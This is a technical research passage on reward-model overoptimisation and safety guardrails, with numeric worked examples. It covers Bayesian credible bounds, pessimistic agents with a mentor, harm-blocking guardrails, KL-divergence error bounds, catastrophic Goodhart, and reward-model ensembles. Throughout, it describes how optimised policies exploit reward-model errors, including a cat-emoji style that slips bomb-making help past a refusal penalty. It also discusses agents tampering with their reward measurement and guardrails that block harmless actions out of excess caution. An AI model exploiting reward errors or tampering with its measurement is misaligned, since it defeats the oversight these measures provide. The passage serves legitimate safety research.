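Given any score x, a candidate's true value lies above this bound with probability 95%. The other candidates' scores carry no information about that value, so the probability is still 95% for the top-scoring candidate, however many candidates the optimiser searches.

Now suppose the developer wrongly sets the prior variance to 4. The calculated posterior has mean 0.8x and variance 0.8, and the bound becomes

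0.8x − 1.645 × 0.894 = 0.8x − 1.471.

The true values have not changed. Given x, θ is still normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so the bound's coverage is

Φ((1.471 − 0.3x) / 0.707),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Coverage falls as the score rises. For a candidate chosen at random, the average over all scores is needed. The difference θ − 0.8x equals 0.2θ minus 0.8 times the noise, and its standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.64) = 0.825. Average coverage is therefore Φ(1.471/0.825), or 96%.

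The expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 1,000 has an expected score of 4.58, and coverage at that score is Φ(0.14), or 55%. The best of a million has an expected score of 6.88, where coverage is Φ(−0.84), or 20%. The table adds a third bound, x − 1.645, which is calculated from the score without a prior.

| Candidates searched | Expected top score | Coverage, right prior | Coverage, prior variance 4 | Coverage, no prior |
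|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random) | 0 | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 95% | 72% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 95% | 55% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 95% | 20% | 0.6% |

The figures below the first row are for the expected top score. Averaging over all possible top scores would change them by only a few percentage points.

A developer who checked the wrong bound on randomly chosen outputs would find 96% coverage and miss the fault, which appears only among the outputs the optimiser favours. A prior variance of 4 overstates how common outstanding candidates are, so the developer attributes too much of a very high score to merit. A prior that is too narrow has the opposite effect. With a prior variance of 0.5, the bound covers a random candidate 90% of the time and the best of 1,000 candidates 99% of the time. So if the prior has the right mean, a developer who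 expects a long search has reason to err towards a prior that is too narrow rather than too wide.

An analyst can detect this mistake from the scores. With a prior variance of 4, the scores should have a variance of 5, but their actual variance is 2, and 1,000 scores are enough to distinguish the two. A hierarchical model estimates the prior variance from the scores, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical model themselves. This repair works here because the noise variance is known and all the distributions are normal. If the noise variance were unknown, the scores would give only the total variance, not the share due to noise. A model that fits most scores well could also be wrong about the rare high ones.

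The uniform frequentist bound protects against these mistakes. At the expected top score of 4.58, the Bayesian bound with the right prior is 1.13, while the uniform bound for 1,000 candidates is 4.58 − 3.89 = 0.69. The uniform bound is 0.44 lower because it also has to hold for unlucky sets of true values. If all 1,000 true values were zero, the Bayesian bound would be too high for the top candidate unless every score was below 2.33, which has a probability of 0.99 to the power 1,000, or 0.004%. The uniform bound would still hold 95% of the time.

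Similar failures can occur in practice. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above the level from random assignment. A standard method fits a model of employment, uses it to choose the assignments and then estimates the benefit with a fitted model. The estimated gain was around 60%.

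A common precaution is to fit one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to judge it. Bastani and colleagues show that this still produces false gains if both models share a bias. One of their examples uses ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero and is equivalent to Bayesian estimation with a normal prior centred on zero. The true model is in the fitted family and the fit is accurate on data like the original, but the false gain can still be arbitrarily large. The bias is small for decisions common in the data but large for those the new policy prefers.

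### An agent that plans for the worst likely world

Some guarantees hold in the actual world and not merely on average over the prior. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove one for an idealised agent that learns by acting. The agent has a countable collection of world-models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward after every action. At each step the agent does the following:

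1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a share s of the posterior.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the models it has kept.
3. It either acts on that policy or lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. It is more likely to ask the mentor when the mentor might earn much more, and always asks if the best worst-case reward is zero.

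Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem applies to any event E that has never happened, even one the designers don't know about or can't describe. With high probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might.

The proof compares the true world with a doctored copy, which is identical until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. Before E happens, both make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The posterior probability of the true world is also unlikely to collapse. The chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k. The doctored copy therefore keeps at least 1/k of its own prior probability with probability at least 1 − 1/k. If s is close enough to 1, the models left out hold too little probability to include the copy, so the agent must have kept it. Any action that causes E then has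 a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent either chooses another action or asks the mentor. Writing w for the copy's prior probability, the result is

P(the agent ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − s) / w.

A 95% set gives no protection under this formula unless w is above 5%. If w is one in a million, cutting the risk to 1% requires a set containing 99.999999% of the posterior probability. That coverage is far higher than the earlier argument required, because the theorem holds in the true world however improbable it was under the prior.

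The theorem assumes that the collection contains the true world and, for every event of interest, its doctored copy, each with positive prior probability. Cohen and Hutter ensure that the doctored copies are in the collection by including every world-model below a given level of computational complexity. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no bound on how long this takes and report no experiment.

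Cohen and Hutter reply that the truth's small prior probability matters less than it seems. If the mentor first acts for a long time, the resulting posterior can serve as a new prior and may give the true world a high probability. This solves only part of the problem, because the mentor's data cannot make the doctored copy more probable relative to the truth. Suppose the prior halves for every extra bit in a world-model's description and that describing E takes 20 bits. The copy stays about a million times less probable than the truth however long the mentor acts, so limiting the risk to 1% still requires s to be within about one part in 100 million of 1.

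### Bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea into a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm might be too high. Several theories of the world fit the data, and each assigns its own probability of harm to a proposed action. The guardrail uses the highest probability assigned by any plausible theory.

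The first bound assumes independent observations from a single distribution and theories that all make different predictions. Under these assumptions, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. From that point on, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm cannot have a higher posterior probability than the true theory, so it must assign at least as high a probability to harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed to reach that point.

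An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are not independent. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction a of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if a < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

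true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept theories,

at every step and for every possible action. The proof relies on the same limit on how far the truth's posterior probability can fall. Since the bound covers every action at once, an optimiser that proposes a million actions is no more likely to break it than one that proposes ten.

They tested both guardrails on a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten known features, and its average reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden list. The hidden list is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts with exactly this prior. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and the agent dies. Otherwise the game ends after 25 steps, or sooner if the guardrail blocks every action.

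In 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail blocked almost everything when *a* was very small, so deaths and rewards were both low. When *a* was close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theory explains why it is hard to get both safety and reward here. Each list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 5% requires *a* to be below about 0.00005.

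A second measurement shows why average coverage can mislead. When a was large, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm for most actions. But for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%, the estimate was usually too low. The good average came from less dangerous actions. The experiment does not test what happens when the prior is wrong, because the agent's prior matched the process that generated the hidden lists.

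Both papers also consider an agent that tampers with the measurement of reward or harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the data record actual harm with one in which they record only reported harm. The two theories make the same predictions until someone interferes with the reports, so a guardrail with a small enough *a* keeps both. If interference is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Cohen and Hutter argue informally for a similar conclusion about an agent that could seize control of its own reward.

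### If the truth has no prior probability

These guarantees fail if the true theory has a prior probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, under which heads has a probability of either p or 1 − p. If p is 0.6, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds favour one of the two false theories by more than 10¹⁷ to 1. As tossing continues, the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If heads means harm, then much of the time the guardrail uses a probability of 40% when the true one is 50%. At those odds, no practical choice of a would keep the theory that gives 60%.

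A reward or cost model usually has continuous parameters, and a continuous prior gives each value a probability of zero, so the theorems for countable collections do not apply directly. Storing the parameters in a computer makes the collection finite but does not help much. A last layer with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Even if one of them were exactly right, a uniform prior would give it a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁶, and *a* would have to be smaller still. Treating settings with nearly equal costs as a single theory would raise this probability, but the theorems do not cover that approximation.

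The simpler argument with four premises avoids this difficulty because it averages over the prior, so no single value has to have positive probability. But it requires the prior to be accurate for the unusual, high-scoring policies that an optimiser finds. Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent and the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. A later section discusses what this means for credible regions.

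### Caution and approximation

Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is tractable only with very simple collections of models, and hope practical approximations will keep its good behaviour. They also argue informally that caution need not make the agent useless. An agent with s = 99% can use any pattern in which it is more than 99% confident, and they think people very often miss such patterns. But their theorem may need a much larger s, and the argument is less convincing for an agent that has to be 99.999999% sure.

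Bengio and colleagues consider excessive caution an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and a guardrail that keeps such theories would block useful actions for ever. They suggest that a mentor's demonstrations of harmless behaviour might help. To make the calculation feasible, they propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior, and perhaps another to search for cautious theories.

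Such a network would make errors, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to prevent the agent from learning to exploit them. With these errors, the developer would no longer be calculating the probability of safety exactly, and even simple sampling error can cause this problem. Suppose a developer checks each policy against 100 fresh draws from a correct posterior and accepts it if it is safe under at least 95 of them. A policy whose exact probability of safety is 85% passes this test 0.16% of the time, but a search through 1,000 such policies has a 79% chance of finding at least one that passes. A developer who knew the exact probabilities would reject them all.

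## How much error optimisation finds, and the width needed to cover it

A safety margin works only if it is at least as large as the reward model's error on the policy the optimiser returns. Experiments with a gold reward measure that error directly by scoring every answer with both the learned and the gold reward. The gap between the two scores grows as optimisation continues. In the worst case, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations covers this gap only up to about 1.35 nats of divergence from the reference policy, which a best-of-10 search exceeds.

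### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements. Their gold reward, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing, used the rest to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each. They scaled the gold reward to have a variance of 1 and shifted it so that the reference policy averaged 0.

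With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If gold reward peaks at 4 nats, the policy is therefore no better than the reference policy once it reaches 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 answers. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes.

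Results for single prompts are less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 was slightly higher than the sponge's.

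Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as the models grew. Gao and colleagues link β mainly to answers unlike the training data. They attribute the rest of the gap, which is present from the start, to selection for noise.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With 2,000 comparisons, a reward model's test loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. Four passes through the same data left it at 0.684, whereas 8,000 distinct comparisons brought it down to 0.655. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between its two scores was almost the same.

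The KL divergence is an imperfect guide to how much error an optimiser has found. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty raised the learned score at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, confirm on newer models that reinforcement learning gains less reward per nat of divergence than best-of-n does. They used samples from the reference policy to estimate the highest learned reward any policy could reach at each divergence. Best-of-n came close to that limit on both tasks, summarisation and safety, while two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. Reinforcement learning therefore probably finds less error per nat than best-of-n, as well as less reward.

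### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, after repeating the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They sampled answers from a small Qwen3 model and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, which takes a best-of-n policy to about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any n.

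That peak rose in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Across ten reward models of the smallest size, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not separate it from √log M for the smallest models. The test favoured √log M for the larger models when the labels had no noise. Random labels, which disagreed with the gold reward about a third of the time, lowered the fit to around 95%. Either way, returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

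Their explanation treats the task as picking the best of many random numbers. Suppose that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, and that a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A policy within K nats of the reference policy that learns from M comparisons then gains at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about the others. Once K is well above log(pM), extra divergence cannot add much more gold reward, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget grow with log(pM). If p were 1, the two limits would meet at about 7 nats for 600 comparisons and 13 nats for 300,000. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the formula is more useful for deciding how fast to raise the budget than for deciding where to set it.

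In this theory, gold reward levels off at large budgets but never falls. The proof uses the posterior mean of each answer's reward as the reward model. For any policy chosen from the data alone, the policy's average score under this model equals its expected gold reward. This property protects a Bayesian with a correct posterior from the optimiser's curse. The fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured therefore suggests that their reward models were not correct posterior means.

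Aouad and colleagues got the same scaling when they reweighted the sampled answers in proportion to exp(r/β), the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem. But they did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, and their labels came from a model rather than people.

Methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summarisation, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Quality mostly rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Some runs peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, one of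 the three methods.

Rafailov and colleagues blame poor data support and give an example with three possible answers. Raters compare only the first two, and each wins once. The training loss then depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities, so a policy that gives nearly all its probability to the unrated third answer can fit the data as well as any other.

### A bound on the error within a KL budget

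For the worst case, let h be the error in the learned reward (learned minus true), shifted by a constant for each prompt so that it averages zero under the reference policy. The shift loses nothing for rewards, because comparisons don't determine that constant. The zero point does matter for a cost model, so the developer has to add back any average error on the reference policy's answers.

The error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number t,

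E₀[exp(t · h)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2),

where E₀ averages over the reference policy's answers. Roughly, this means that large errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Now take any policy π within K nats of the reference policy π₀, and let Q be the distribution proportional to π₀ · exp(t · h). Writing out the KL divergence between π and Q gives

KL(π ‖ Q) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − t · E_π[h] + log E₀[exp(t · h)].

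The left-hand side cannot be negative, so for every positive t

E_π[h] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which leaves

E_π[h] ≤ σ√(2K).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound for the reward, but the proof works for any function of the answer, including the error. If the error is normally distributed, a policy can reach the bound exactly, because moving the whole distribution of errors up by σ√(2K) makes the policy diverge from the reference policy by exactly K nats. The exact formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues also gives the square-root bound in the normal case, although they describe the bound as unachievable.

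### From nats to κ

A margin of κσ covers the worst policy in the budget when κ ≥ √(2K). For normally distributed errors, the table compares this requirement with the average error of an optimiser that ignores true quality and selects the answer with the largest error.

| Optimisation | KL divergence (nats) | κ needed, √(2K) | Average error if selecting on error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.4 | 1.67 | 1.54σ |
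| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 3.44 | 3.24σ |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10 | 4.47 | 4.3σ |
| Any policy within 50 nats | 50 | 10 | up to 10σ |

A given κ covers budgets of up to κ²/2 nats. The 95% chance constraint, with κ = 1.645, covers 1.35 nats. The ten-parameter ellipsoid has κ = 4.28, which seemed excessive for a single policy, but it covers only 9.2 nats. The thousand-parameter ellipsoid covers about 540 nats.

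These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that two different spreads are equal. In the bound, σ is the spread of the error across answers from the reference policy. In a tightened constraint, κ multiplies the posterior standard deviation of the new policy's average reward or cost, which is the spread of that average across plausible parameter values. The figures also assume that this standard deviation stays the same however far the policy moves.

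### When the posterior widens

A good posterior widens for policies whose answers are unlike the data, so a fixed κ gives a larger margin for those policies.

Suppose the reward depends linearly on ten features of an answer, which are independent standard normal variables in the reference policy's answers. The posterior over their weights is also independent and normal, with standard deviation 0.1 for each weight. The reward model's error then typically has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10 = 0.32 over the reference policy's answers. With 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, a policy can shift its average features by a distance of √20 = 4.47 in any one direction. If it shifts them in the direction of the error, the reward model overestimates its average reward by 0.32 × 4.47 = 1.41. A fixed margin of 1.645 × 0.32 = 0.52 covers only a little over a third of that overestimate.

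But the posterior standard deviation of the shifted policy's average reward is 0.1 × 4.47 = 0.45. If the posterior is correct and the optimiser has no information beyond the data, the true reward differs from the estimate by a normal amount with that standard deviation, so a margin of 1.645 × 0.45 = 0.74 covers the error 95% of the time. At 50 nats the standard deviation is 1.0, and κ = 1.645 still gives 95% coverage, while the fixed margin of 0.52 gives only 70%. Because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the size of the shift, the κ a developer needs here does not depend on the budget, and even the worst shift requires a κ of only about √10, or 3.2.

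The worst shift is also not the one that an optimiser would usually choose. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for how much any score changes when a policy optimises a learned reward r with a KL penalty β. Applied to the error, it becomes

E_π[h] = Cov₀(h, w), where w = exp(r/β) / E₀[exp(r/β)].

The covariance is over the reference policy's answers, and w is the factor by which optimisation multiplies an answer's probability. Errors do damage only to the extent that they correlate with high learned scores. If r is a correct posterior mean, it has already been shrunk towards the prior, and the expected error of every answer, given the data, is zero. The expected covariance is therefore also zero, whatever the budget. The bound describes the worst policy within K nats, and a correct posterior does not tend to lead the optimiser to that policy, so the bound is consistent with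 the claim that a correct posterior stays correct after selection.

Ordinary reward models lack this protection. Developers usually fit them to recorded choices by maximum likelihood instead of averaging over a posterior, so high scores tend to come with positive errors. Even a Bayesian posterior loses the protection when its prior is too wide, as in the earlier example where coverage for the best of 1,000 candidates fell to 55%. A developer who doubts the posterior mean but trusts σ has reason to use the wider margin of √(2K). Experiments are needed to show whether practical uncertainty estimates, such as disagreement within an ensemble, widen fast enough.

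The gold-reward experiments give some reason to doubt that errors are sub-Gaussian. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the learned score grew roughly in proportion to d, while the gold reward under best-of-n included a loss of βd². The gap between the two therefore contains a term proportional to d², which equals K. If the error were sub-Gaussian with a fixed scale, the gap could grow at most in proportion to √K, so the fitted curves could not hold for arbitrarily large K.

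Mroueh also gives a bound for errors with somewhat heavier tails, known as sub-gamma:

E_π[h] ≤ σ√(2K) + cK,

where c measures how heavy the upper tail is. This has the same shape as the measured gap, though data that stop at 10 nats cannot settle the question. The difference in width would be large. For an error with an exponential distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the worst policy within 10 nats has an average error of 12.6 instead of 4.5. Within 50 nats the figure is 54 instead of 10.

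### Heavy-tailed errors

If the tail is heavier still, no finite κ is enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(tx) · P(h > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward has such a tail under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average learned reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

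The proof moves a little probability to extreme values. Suppose the error h satisfies P(h > x) = 1/x³ for every x above 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.87. Under the reference policy, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference policy, has an average error about 15 higher but diverges from the reference policy by only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million, once in 100,000 answers, has the same increase in average error with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Larger errors require less divergence because, for a given amount of probability moved, the increase in average error is proportional to the size of the errors, while the divergence grows only with the logarithm of their rarity under the reference policy.

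When the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy cannot be much better than it, so all of the extra score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They claim only that the KL penalty does not rule out such policies, not that training will find them. A bounded reward would rule them out.

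Optimisation can fail even with light-tailed error if the error depends on true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They also give an example without independence. True quality is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet as the threshold on learned score rises, the average quality of answers above it tends to zero, because nearly all of them are ordinary answers with a large error. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, though they allow that those reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors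 instead.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. They then used a search algorithm adapted from attacks on chatbots to look for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best string they found was so improbable that producing it in 1% of answers would use about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. An optimiser could gain far more from 13 nats by choosing among ordinary answers.

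This is good evidence against an easily exploited heavy tail in Starling's reward, but only indirect evidence about its error. Kwa and colleagues think a light-tailed reward is unlikely to mask a heavy-tailed error, because true quality would need a heavy tail that offset it. Their search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

### Why low average error is not enough

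Checking the reward model on a sample of typical answers can underestimate σ, because the sample can miss a rare, large error that an optimiser can make common. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises proofs about this problem that compare a reward model's average error on its training distribution with the regret of the policy that optimises it. Regret is how far that policy's true reward falls short of the best possible.

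If the training distribution gives every answer some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest answer, and a language model can produce a vast number of very rare answers. For any fixed tolerance, the guarantee fails when there is a bad policy whose answers hardly appear in the training data. Lukas reports a similar result for RLHF with Bradley–Terry comparisons and a KL penalty, where the guarantee fails if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives at least one bad answer a low enough probability.

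The post gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model has learned to penalise answers that help with such a request, but these answers can be written in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data contain almost no answers in that style, so a reward model can score them highly with hardly any effect on its average error.

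Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of giving such an answer, and the reward model overrates it by 100 and makes no other errors. The average error is then 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A policy that always gives this answer diverges from the reference policy by 13.8 nats and has an average error of 100, or 1,000 standard deviations. A KL penalty of 0.1 per nat would take only 1.4 off its score. A developer who used this standard deviation as σ in σ√(2K) would have expected an error of at most 0.53.

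The bound still holds, but the sub-Gaussian scale of this error is 19, not its standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equal for a normal error but can differ greatly when a few answers account for all of the error. Sampling will seldom reveal the difference, because a sample of 16,000 answers, the number that Kwa and colleagues drew from Llama, would have a 1.6% chance of including the overrated one.

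These proofs concern the worst case. A single bad reward model within the error tolerance is enough to make a data distribution count as unsafe, and Lukas leaves open how often training produces one. A credible region instead depends on how probable the bad reward model is given the data. But comparisons that never include the cat-emoji style cannot distinguish a reward model that overrates it from one that does not. Whether the region allows for the error therefore depends on the prior and on how the network extends its scores to answers that no rater has seen.

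## Ensembles and Bayesian reward models tested under optimisation

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a neural network with millions of weights, so developers approximate it, most often by training several reward models and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty. Judging each answer by the lowest score from five models prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 answers, but only reduced it in reinforcement learning. Disagreement does not reveal errors that all the models share, and policies have learned to exploit such errors.

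### Three approximate posteriors

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built an ensemble by training five copies of one pretrained language model on the same comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The spread of the five scores therefore measures only how much an answer's reward depends on these random choices.

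This spread can differ greatly from a posterior's. Suppose the developer trains only the final layer, and the comparisons are enough to determine all its weights. The training loss then has a single minimum, and with enough training all five copies reach it and agree perfectly, even if the dataset is small and the posterior is wide. If the comparisons carry no information about some combination of weights, each copy keeps its random starting value for that combination, so the disagreement depends on how the developer drew those values.

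The lowest score from five reward models means little unless the models share a common zero, which training on comparisons does not set. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It takes the most probable weights and measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from them. The approximate posterior is a normal distribution centred on those weights, with covariance

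Σ = (H + I/v)⁻¹.

Here H is the curvature of the training loss (summed over the data), I is the identity matrix and v is the variance of a normal prior on each weight. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the curvature for the difference in reward is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7. With a weak prior, the standard deviation is 1/√19.7, or 0.23. In a direction that no comparison bears on, the curvature is zero and the variance is v, so the posterior's width there comes entirely from the prior.

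*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies this to low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter keeps a pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, that means 16,000 trainable weights instead of a million. The paper also treats the reward as linear in these weights near their fitted values. An answer's reward then has variance gᵀΣg, where g lists how fast the reward changes with each weight, as in the earlier linear case. The approximation covers only adapter weights close to one solution, so it leaves out quite different solutions that fit the data equally well and any uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

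A Bayesian last layer is the same linear case, with g replaced by the features that the frozen network computes for an answer. Hahami and colleagues point out that this needs just one run of the network and one matrix–vector product per answer. But this method ignores uncertainty about the features. If the network computes the same features for a thorough answer and a padded one, the two get the same score and uncertainty.

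Two 2024 papers tested methods of this kind. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* describes an ensemble of three final layers on one shared network. It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning eventually lowered the gold reward and that the ensemble mitigated this. Zhang et al., in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimated uncertainty from the last layer's features and trained policies to do well under unfavourable rewards. They report better results on dialogue and summarisation in a human-assisted evaluation.

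Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put a distribution on the probability that one answer beats another, rather than on the model's weights. With a uniform prior at full weight, one observed win gives a best-fitting probability of 2/3 instead of 1. They describe this as preventing over-optimisation, but their proof covers how the reward model fits its data, not whether a policy optimised against the model would exploit its errors.

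Most of the methods tested lower the score of each answer separately, whereas the tightened constraint described earlier applies to a policy's average score. In the linear case, adjusting each answer is at least as cautious for the same κ because, by the triangle inequality, the average of the separate margins is at least as large as the margin on the average.

### Five reward models instead of one

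Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They combined the ensemble's five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

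The main best-of-n test used reward models with 44 million parameters and searched up to 12,500 answers, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The ensembles ended with up to about 30% more gold reward than single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. Gold reward did not fall when answers were chosen by the ensemble's lowest score or by its average minus a variance penalty, but it did fall under the plain average when the labels were noisy. Averaging only dilutes a single model's error, so if one of five models overrates an answer by 10 points, the average still rises by 2.

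Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 per nat prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 per nat, and the policy then gained much less gold reward. Most of these runs stayed below 150 nats, but this figure is not comparable with the 8.4 nats for best-of-n because Coste and colleagues estimated it differently.

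The benefit persisted with a reward model almost as large as the policy, and with different amounts of data. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

### Different pretraining and shared errors

All of Coste and colleagues' ensemble members started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this matters. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built some ensembles whose members differed in pretraining and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

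On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones predicted the raters' choices 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 25 models differed much more on the answers that optimisation selects. Two models with different pretraining picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. When one model picked an answer, models with other pretraining scored it much lower than models with the same pretraining did. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning therefore understates the uncertainty about answers an optimiser selects. Using larger models did not remove this gap.

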